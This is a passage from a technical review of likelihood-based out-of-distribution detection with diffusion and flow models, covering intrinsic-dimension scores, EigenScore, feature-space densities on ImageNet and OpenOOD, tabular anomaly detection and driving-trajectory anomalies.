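These AUROCs are optimistic because Kamkari and colleagues used the OOD labels to find the best pairs of thresholds. Since one of the thresholds can always be switched off, the combined AUROC can't fall below that of the likelihood alone. On the four dataset pairs for which they also report dimension alone, the two-threshold result equals the better of the two single results for both models. For the flow trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on SVHN, dimension alone already gives 0.936. With the datasets swapped, it gives 0.014, and the combined result comes entirely from the likelihood.

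In practice, a user has to fix both thresholds in advance and divide the allowed false alarm rate between them. One way to do this is to rank an image separately by likelihood and by dimension, and use the more suspicious rank, as SITN does. Suppose the dimension scores are Gaussian with an AUROC of 0.936, the likelihood never flags an OOD image, and the two are independent among ID images. The combined AUROC would then be about 0.89, which is still good, and the detector would work in both directions.

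The value of 0.014 also shows that dimension is largely a measure of complexity. On CIFAR-10 against SVHN, flagging images with small compressed files works nearly as well as using dimension. Dimension has the advantage that it comes from the model and doesn't require a suitable compressor. But neither method helps much when the OOD images are about as complex as the ID images, as with CIFAR-100.

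In their most informative experiment, Kamkari and colleagues replaced the ID test images with samples from the model itself. The model's density is exactly right for these samples, so poor fit can't explain a failure. The reversal nevertheless got worse, and the flow trained on CIFAR-10 almost always gave house numbers a higher likelihood than its own samples. The AUROC was 0.014 for likelihood alone and 0.950 for the two-threshold rule. This is strong evidence that likelihood can fail as a detector even when the density is correct for the ID data. The experiment does not rule out misestimation in the original comparison, because the density that the flow learned may still differ from that of CIFAR-10 photographs.

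They also checked whether numerical error could cause the reversal in the diffusion model. Their main results use only 25 Euler steps and 25 probes per image, which is coarse. Increasing either number to as many as 500 changed the likelihoods, but the same dataset still had the higher ones.

The main practical drawback is the amount of computation. For a 32 × 32 colour image, the diffusion estimate takes more than 3,072 network evaluations, at least three times as many as a likelihood usually needs, and then requires computing the singular values of a matrix with more than nine million entries. The Jacobian of a continuous flow would take far more computation, since each of its 3,072 columns has to be calculated along the whole path, and Bomatter and colleagues call it prohibitive for flow matching. In principle, one can convert the velocity into a score and use the diffusion estimate instead.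 The sum of the derivatives of x̂ at one low noise level would take even less computation, because Hutchinson's estimator applies to it, though the random error might hide small differences in dimension.

### The largest eigenvalues

Shoushtari, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *EigenScore*, use the same derivatives at higher noise levels. Many clean images could lie behind one noisy image, and their covariance matrix describes how uncertain the network's guess is. If the noise has standard deviation σ and J_x̂ is the Jacobian of the guess x̂ with respect to the noisy image, then

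$$\operatorname{Cov}[\,\text{clean image}\mid\text{noisy image}\,] = \sigma^2 J_{\hat x}.$$

Its eigenvalues are the variances in the main directions of uncertainty. EigenScore adds up the largest few at each of several noise levels, standardizes the sums with ID training data, and adds them together. A high total marks an image as OOD.

The method finds the leading eigenvectors of the Jacobian without computing the whole matrix. It starts from a few random directions and replaces each direction v with the difference between the guesses for the noisy image shifted slightly along v and slightly against it. Repeating this step while keeping the directions at right angles makes them converge to the leading eigenvectors. With three directions, five noise levels and 20 noise draws per level, one repetition takes 600 network evaluations.

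The argument for the method has a gap. On OOD images, a denoiser trained on ID data must have at least as large an average error as one trained on the OOD data. Shoushtari and colleagues conclude from this that the ID denoiser's error is larger on OOD images than on ID images, which is the difference a detector needs. But the denoiser's error on ID images may be even larger, as Goodier and Campbell found when they tested a CIFAR-10 model on house numbers.

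Up to the factor σ², the sum of all the eigenvalues is the sum of derivatives in the divergence, and it is small for simple images. A detector that flags large sums should therefore tend to accept house numbers, much as the likelihood does. Keeping only the largest eigenvalues may avoid part of this problem, because they describe uncertainty about the coarse content of the image. The results fit this explanation, with the denoising error averaging an AUROC of 0.652 over twelve pairs and EigenScore with comparable settings averaging 0.834. A single eigenvalue did slightly better than three, with 0.840.

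Using a validation set to choose the number of noise levels and the averaging method raised the average to 0.869. The lower, untuned average is the safer guide for users who have no OOD examples to tune on, because the settings matter for some dataset pairs. On CIFAR-10 against SVHN, for example, going from five noise levels to ten lowered the AUROC from 0.778 to 0.627.

The most striking result is an AUROC of 0.884 on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, where most other detectors score below 0.62. With the two datasets swapped, it is 0.652. The 0.884 result needs replication before anyone relies on it, because several baselines in the same paper differ greatly from earlier results. The table compares AUROCs for CIFAR-10 against SVHN.

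| Detector | Heng and colleagues | Shoushtari and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of a diffusion model | 0.091 | 0.545 |
| DoSE | 0.955 | 0.752 |
| DiffPath with the CelebA model | 0.910 | 0.729 |
| Reconstruction after adding noise | 0.390 | 0.944 |
| Reconstruction after masking | 0.992 | 0.821 |

The likelihood row is the most worrying, because the reversal on this pair is one of the most replicated results in the field. When the model is trained on SVHN and CIFAR-10 is the foreign data, the likelihood reaches only 0.635 in Shoushtari and colleagues' comparison, while other groups get 0.98 or more. The models, data preparation or likelihood calculation must differ in some important way. EigenScore's average lead over the next-best detector in Shoushtari and colleagues' comparison, 0.869 to 0.817, is much smaller than any of the differences in the table.

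## Likelihood in feature space and on low-dimensional data

Image models give simple pictures high density largely because most of the likelihood comes from local pixel patterns. One can remove those patterns from the input instead of correcting the likelihood afterwards. A pretrained encoder, such as an image classifier without its last layer, turns each image x into a feature vector z = E(x) with a few hundred or a few thousand entries. A diffusion or flow model learns the density of these vectors from ID images, and the detection score is −log p(z). The ODE calculation is the same, but it needs no dequantization noise because features are not whole numbers.

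A model trained on an encoder's features gives the likelihood of a feature vector z, not of the image x. Many images can share nearly the same vector, so the change-of-variables formula can't convert p(z) into p(x). Le Lan and Dinh showed that density rankings depend on the representation. The encoder determines that representation and also discards information. Ideally, an encoder trained to recognize objects discards the smoothness of a house-number image and keeps the fact that it shows digits.

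### A small diffusion model on ImageNet features

Ding and colleagues first tried this on CIFAR-10 and SVHN. They trained a diffusion model on features from ResNet-18, a convolutional network trained to classify CIFAR-10 images. This model gave SVHN's house numbers lower likelihoods than CIFAR-10 images, whereas a diffusion model of the pixels had given them higher ones.

Their main test uses ImageNet-1K, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, as the ID data. Three of the OOD sets (OpenImage-O, Textures and iNaturalist) differ clearly from it, and the fourth, ImageNet-O, is closer. The density model is a fully connected network with 12 residual blocks and trains in about 12 minutes on one GPU. An adaptive solver with Hutchinson's estimator computes 1,500 likelihoods per second, not counting the encoder's running time. That is roughly 500 times the rate Bomatter and colleagues reached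 on pixels.

With features from a vision transformer (ViT), the average AUROC over the four sets was 0.952. Two other detectors that need only features did worse. A nearest-neighbour detector, which measures the distance to the 50th-nearest training vector, reached 0.925. Residual, which measures how much of the vector lies outside the main directions of variation, reached 0.929. The gain of 4.11 percentage points over Residual reported in the text is for OpenImage-O alone. The average gain is about 2.3 points over Residual and 2.5 over a variant of it.

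Ding and colleagues list this result as needing no labels. The density model needs none, but the encoder was trained on labelled images from ImageNet-21K, a much larger collection that may include categories similar to the OOD images. Li and colleagues noticed a similar sudden improvement on ImageNet-OOD, a test set drawn from ImageNet-21K, when classifiers had been pretrained on ImageNet-21K.

A second version uses labels. The classifier predicts a class c for the image, and a class-conditional diffusion model computes log p(z|c), so the detector compares the image only with ID images of that class. The average AUROC rose to 0.964, just above the 0.962 of ViM, which combines Residual with the classifier's outputs. At a threshold that accepts 95% of ID images, the conditional model accepted 17% of the OOD images on average and ViM accepted 18%. On ImageNet-O, the conditional model accepted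 33%.

### How much the encoder decides

ViT has the best results of the nine encoders. The table shows the AUROC of the three detectors that use only features, averaged over the same four OOD sets.

| Encoder | Type | Dimensions | Likelihood | Nearest neighbours | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | Transformer, labels | 768 | 0.952 | 0.925 | 0.929 |
| Swin | Transformer, labels | 1,024 | 0.916 | 0.922 | 0.929 |
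| DeiT | Transformer, labels | 768 | 0.829 | 0.855 | 0.842 |
| ResNet50d | Convolutional, labels | 2,048 | 0.832 | 0.897 | 0.870 |
| RepVGG | Convolutional, labels | 2,560 | 0.820 | 0.878 | 0.842 |
| BiT | Convolutional, labels | 2,048 | 0.817 | 0.852 | 0.841 |
| DINOv2 | Transformer, no labels | 768 | 0.932 | 0.931 | 0.922 |
| DINO | Transformer, no labels | 768 | 0.872 | 0.873 | 0.900 |
| MAE | Transformer, no labels | 768 | 0.638 | 0.666 | 0.655 |

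Changing the encoder changes the likelihood's AUROC by up to 0.31, while changing the detector on a fixed encoder changes AUROC by at most 0.065. The likelihood is the best of the three detectors only with ViT and DINOv2, and its lead with DINOv2 is negligible. It is the worst with the other seven encoders. Conditioning on the predicted class improves the likelihood's AUROC by about one point, but ViM still does better with every labelled encoder except ViT.

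Ding and colleagues suggest that convolutional features are harder to model because they have more dimensions and because the activation function sets negative values to zero, which makes their distribution asymmetric. That can't be the whole explanation, since DeiT has the same architecture and dimension as ViT and does almost as badly as the convolutional encoders.

A reversal can still happen in feature space, as it does with MAE. MAE is trained to fill in hidden parts of an image, which rewards keeping details of appearance. On iNaturalist, the likelihood of MAE features has an AUROC of 0.414, and the other two detectors also fall below 0.5.

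The small differences between detectors are easier to understand if we treat nearest neighbours as a density estimate too. If the k-th nearest of n training vectors is at distance r, a ball of radius r around z holds about k/n of the probability mass. Its volume is a constant C times r^d in d dimensions, so

$$p(z) \approx \frac{k/n}{C\,r^d}, \qquad -\log p(z) \approx d\log r + \text{constant}.$$

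Ranking by distance is therefore the same as ranking by this estimate. Järve and colleagues make the same point about several popular feature detectors, and it also applies to the similarity signal in Kim and Yoon's SPEM, which uses the single nearest vector. A diffusion model should estimate the density more accurately, but it improves detection only where the distance-based estimate ranks inputs wrongly.

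Results on medical images are similar. Ding and colleagues used microscope images of tissue without tumours as ID data and images with tumours as OOD data. With Uni, an encoder trained on such tissue images, the likelihood had an AUROC of 0.894, compared with 0.884 for nearest neighbours and 0.891 for Residual. With DINO, which was trained on ordinary photographs, all three scored about 0.61. With a third encoder, also trained on tissue images, nearest neighbours scored 0.853 and the likelihood 0.815.

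No density model can recover a difference that the encoder has removed. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. Training had not required the classifier to tell dogs from cats, so the features of the two animals overlapped almost completely. A detector based on the distance to the nearest class average had an AUROC of 0.537.

Larger encoders reduce this problem slowly. To estimate the best possible result, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier to separate ID from OOD features, using examples of both. Even with the largest DINOv2 model, its AUROC on ImageNet-OOD was below 0.95. They call the remaining error irreducible, which is too strong, because a nonlinear classifier might separate the features better.

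The features may also fail to reflect changes that are visible in the pixels. Engineers usually want a classifier to ignore moderate blur or noise, so its features should change little when a lens goes out of focus. The ImageNet test doesn't measure this weakness because its four OOD sets contain different subjects or textures, not damaged versions of ID images.

### ResNet-18 features on OpenOOD

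Järve and colleagues ran a similar experiment on OpenOOD, a public benchmark with encoders and test sets. They fitted a variational diffusion model, which also learns its noise schedule, to standardized ResNet-18 features. They computed the ODE likelihood with 50 Runge–Kutta steps and Hutchinson's estimator. They also tested the base log-density of the noise vector alone and a Gaussian that treats all features as independent.

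OpenOOD separates near-OOD sets, which resemble the ID data, from far-OOD sets. When CIFAR-10 is the ID data, for example, CIFAR-100 is a near-OOD set and SVHN is a far-OOD set. Each cell gives the near-OOD AUROC followed by the far-OOD AUROC. The last column shows the best of six established detectors for each test.

| Training data | Likelihood | Base density only | Simple Gaussian | Best other detector |
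|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.873, 0.917 | 0.894, 0.925 | 0.692, 0.754 | 0.906, 0.935 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.762, 0.794 | 0.759, 0.781 | 0.705, 0.672 | 0.811, 0.829 |
| ImageNet-200 | 0.522, 0.638 | 0.591, 0.711 | 0.709, 0.772 | 0.837, 0.939 |

On CIFAR-10, feature-space likelihoods reach an AUROC of 0.933 against SVHN, compared with about 0.1 for pixel models. Against CIFAR-100, which pixel likelihoods barely distinguish from CIFAR-10, the AUROC is 0.865. The encoder helps here because it learned the ten CIFAR-10 classes from labels.

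On ImageNet-200, a 200-class subset of ImageNet, the likelihood is close to chance on near-OOD images and worse than the simple Gaussian on both near- and far-OOD images. Järve and colleagues suspect that their network was too small or needed more training. In the smaller study by Ding and colleagues, a density model worked on features of 1,000 classes, though from different encoders, so features of 200 classes can't be inherently too complex for such a model.

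A mistake in the ODE is another possibility. Järve and colleagues derive the noise strength g correctly, but their final formula for the velocity contains g where it should contain g². If this is only a misprint, it doesn't affect the results, but a program with the same error would follow the wrong path to the noise. Anyone repeating the experiment should check this first, for instance with the one-dimensional Gaussian example.

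The base density detects OOD images better than the full likelihood on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-200. Järve and colleagues found a likely reason by testing a model early in training. After 59 passes through the data, the base density had begun to separate ID from OOD features, while the full likelihood had not. The network learns the high noise levels first, and errors at low noise levels mainly affect the divergence near the data. On CIFAR-100, the likelihoods of test images had also drifted away from those of training images, which suggests overfitting. The detector must therefore be calibrated on images that neither the encoder nor the density model was trained on.

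A third score was more robust, with AUROCs of 0.809 and 0.857 on ImageNet-200. It takes the classifier's five most probable classes and measures how well the diffusion model predicts the added noise when conditioned on each. The score is high if one class gives much better predictions than the other four. It resembles a classifier's confidence more than a density, so its success is weak evidence that likelihood-based detection works.

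### Whether a better fit means better detection

Zhang and colleagues showed that a worse density model can be better at detecting OOD inputs. Ding and colleagues claim that this doesn't happen in feature space. They trained diffusion models on DINOv2 features with randomly chosen numbers of layers, learning rates and training lengths. Models that gave held-out ID features a higher likelihood also had higher AUROCs.

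Li and colleagues found the opposite with a Gaussian mixture on ResNet-50 features of ImageNet. The mixture has one component per class, centred on the class average μ_c, and all components share the covariance matrix Σ of the features around their class averages. They then moved this matrix gradually towards the identity:

$$\Sigma_\lambda = (1-\lambda)\,\Sigma + \lambda I, \qquad 0 \le \lambda \le 1.$$

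The likelihood of ID features fell as λ rose, but the AUROC on ImageNet-OOD improved at every step.

A model that fits ID data worse can detect OOD data better. Suppose a vector has 100 independent Gaussian features with mean 0. The first has a standard deviation of 1 on ID data and 2 on OOD data, and the other 99 have a standard deviation of 0.01 on both. The true ID density divides each feature by its ID standard deviation, so the 99 uninformative features together affect the likelihood more than the useful one, and the AUROC is only 0.555. A Gaussian model with mean 0 and identity covariance has an average ID log-likelihood about 406 nats lower, but its AUROC is 0.705 because it nearly ignores the 99 narrow features.

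This explanation fits another of their findings, that irrelevant feature directions account for much of the detection error on ImageNet. But ignoring narrow directions doesn't always help. If the OOD data differed from the ID data only in the 99 narrow features, using the identity matrix would hide the difference.

The two results can both hold because the experiments change the model in different ways. A short training run or a bad learning rate leaves many kinds of error, which better training removes. Li and colleagues introduced one particular error that happened to help detection on their OOD data. The encoders and test sets also differ. But the Gaussian mixture is a counterexample to the general claim that better fit improves detection in feature space. Average ID likelihood is a useful check on whether training worked, but it can't be used to predict which type of density model will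 detect best.

Li and colleagues also tested a diffusion transformer trained on ImageNet, using its denoising loss as the detection score. It did reasonably well on iNaturalist but failed badly on Textures, often reconstructing noisy textures accurately although it had never trained on them. The model works on compressed images, which must keep colour and texture so that a decoder can restore the picture. These compressed images are closer to pixels than to a classifier's features, so the failure on Textures is consistent with the good feature-space results. With ViT features, the diffusion model of Ding and colleagues had an AUROC of 0.943 on Textures.

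Li and colleagues also object more broadly that a rare input can still be ID. Suppose half of the ID images show dogs of 1,000 breeds and half show cats of 10 breeds. A model that captures every breed's frequency gives each dog breed one-hundredth the probability of each cat breed. That difference is irrelevant if the aim is to detect other animals, and a better representation would record only "dog" or "cat".

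An encoder can supply this kind of coarse representation, so the objection partly supports the use of features. But the right level of detail depends on what the user counts as out-of-distribution. If an encoder gives all dog breeds the same features, a density fitted to those features can't detect a new breed, however accurate the density is.

### Why reversals are rare in tables

Tabular data, with one row per case and one column per measurement, usually have far fewer dimensions than images. Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026), in *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, tested a likelihood threshold on all 47 tables in ADBench, a public benchmark. They trained NICE, an early layered flow whose volume term is the same for every input, on half of each table's normal rows and tested it on the other half plus the anomalies.

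The flow had an average AUROC of 0.858, the highest of 14 detectors; the next best had 0.836. Each detector's settings were the same for every table, but Kim and colleagues chose them by average AUROC on those same tables, so all the averages are somewhat optimistic. A typicality test did worse than the plain likelihood, as expected when high-likelihood anomalies are uncommon.

The AUROC fell below 0.5 on only one tabular dataset, yeast, where it was 0.465. Eight of the other 13 detectors also scored below 0.5 on yeast, so the dataset seems hard for reasons unrelated to flows.

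Kim and colleagues also propose a formal definition of a reversal, but it is too strict to be useful, and the count of AUROCs below 0.5 is better evidence. The definition requires most of the other detectors to beat the flow, and each one that does to win by more than a chosen margin. Adding one detector that is only slightly better than the flow breaks the second condition. For example, if a marginally better Glow were added to the comparison, Glow's result on CIFAR-10 and SVHN would no longer count as a reversal.

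They attribute the results partly to dimension. When low entropy gives the OOD data a higher average likelihood, this advantage can grow with the number of dimensions. In the earlier Gaussian example, where ID numbers have variance 1 and OOD numbers have variance 0.8, the AUROC is 0.37 with ten numbers per input and almost exactly 0 with 3,072.

This reversal is milder in lower dimensions but doesn't disappear. Kim and colleagues found the same with images that they had reduced to a chosen number of roughly independent components before fitting a flow.

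| Training data (ID) | Foreign data (OOD) | 1,024 components | 256 components | 30 components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.231 | 0.298 | 0.314 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 0.084 | 0.204 | 0.349 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.121 | 0.275 | 0.471 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.992 | 0.949 | 0.852 |

Every AUROC moves towards 0.5 as the dimension falls, but none crosses it. Low dimension alone therefore can't explain why the flow succeeds on so many tabular datasets. The anomalies probably also tend to be more scattered than the normal rows. In the ten-dimensional example, an OOD variance of 1.25 instead of 0.8 would give an AUROC of 0.63.

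The other proposed explanation is that table columns are less strongly related than pixels. Kim and colleagues estimated the intrinsic dimension of each dataset and divided it by the number of columns or pixel values. The ratio was at most 0.02 for the four image collections they list, but 0.42 for a table of satellite measurements and 0.81 for a table of waveforms. Among the 28 tables where the flow ranked third or lower, 82% had a ratio below 0.5. We would need the same percentage for the other 19 tables to judge whether a low ratio predicts poor results.

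The benchmark also contains ten sets of image and text features, and the flow outperformed six other neural detectors on nine of them. The flow's AUROC was 0.953 on CIFAR-10 features but only 0.584 on SVHN features and 0.501 on film reviews. Again, good density estimation doesn't help much if the features barely distinguish normal data from anomalies.

Kim and colleagues don't extend their general claim to tables with many strongly related columns, which gene-expression data can have. They also didn't test continuous flows. Among layered flows, more flexibility brought no clear gain, since the simpler NICE beat RealNVP on every overall measure.

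### Driving trajectories in twelve dimensions

Guillen-Perez applied flow matching to recorded driving to find dangerous or unusual manoeuvres. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation, reduces each eight-second trajectory to 12 numbers that keep over 99% of the variance. The flow models the density of these numbers given the road map, traffic lights and nearby road users.

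He trained the model on 250,000 scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset and tested it on 8,856 others. The AUROC was 0.766, compared with 0.682 for a rule that flags hard braking. However, the "dangerous" labels came from two simple rules: deceleration above 5 m/s² and turning faster than 1.5 radians per second. The AUROC measures agreement with these rules, not with accidents or expert judgements. He found the more interesting cases, such as illegal U-turns and aggressive cut-ins, by looking through low-likelihood scenes, which gives no detection or false alarm rate.

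The labelled events also overlap in likelihood with ordinary driving, which forms two groups, with log-likelihoods near 165 for simple manoeuvres and near 55 for complex ones. The labelled events lie near 50, and none exceeds 130. A threshold at 130 would flag all of them, but also most complex ordinary driving. No labelled event in this sample fell in the high-likelihood group, but that does not establish Guillen-Perez's claim that dangerous events are mathematically excluded from it.

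Two design choices affect what the score means. The model receives the lane nearest to the vehicle's *final* position, so the detector can review recordings but can't warn a driver in real time, and it may fail to flag a car that ends up in the wrong lane. The 12 components also smooth the path, so a brief jerk of the wheel may disappear before the data reaches the flow. One could check for this by measuring the distance between the original path and its smoothed version.

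Third, training gives extra weight to winding and jerky trajectories. If a trajectory x has weight w(x), a perfectly trained flow learns a density proportional to w(x)p(x), not p(x). The weighting helps the model represent rare manoeuvres, but it also raises the likelihood of the abrupt movements that count as dangerous in the test. If the flow were accurate, subtracting log w(x) from the log-likelihood would correct the ranking for scenes with the same context.

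### Queries from an attacker

In security applications, an attacker can adapt the foreign inputs to the detector. Schwarzer and colleagues tested FlowGuard, their filter for queries meant to copy a classifier, against attacks that were fixed in advance. An attacker who knows that the filter rejects low-likelihood queries can search for high-likelihood ones, perhaps with a density-seeking sampler like that of Karczewski and colleagues. The resulting images may be poor queries for copying a classifier, but a convincing test would have to include attacks adapted to the filter.
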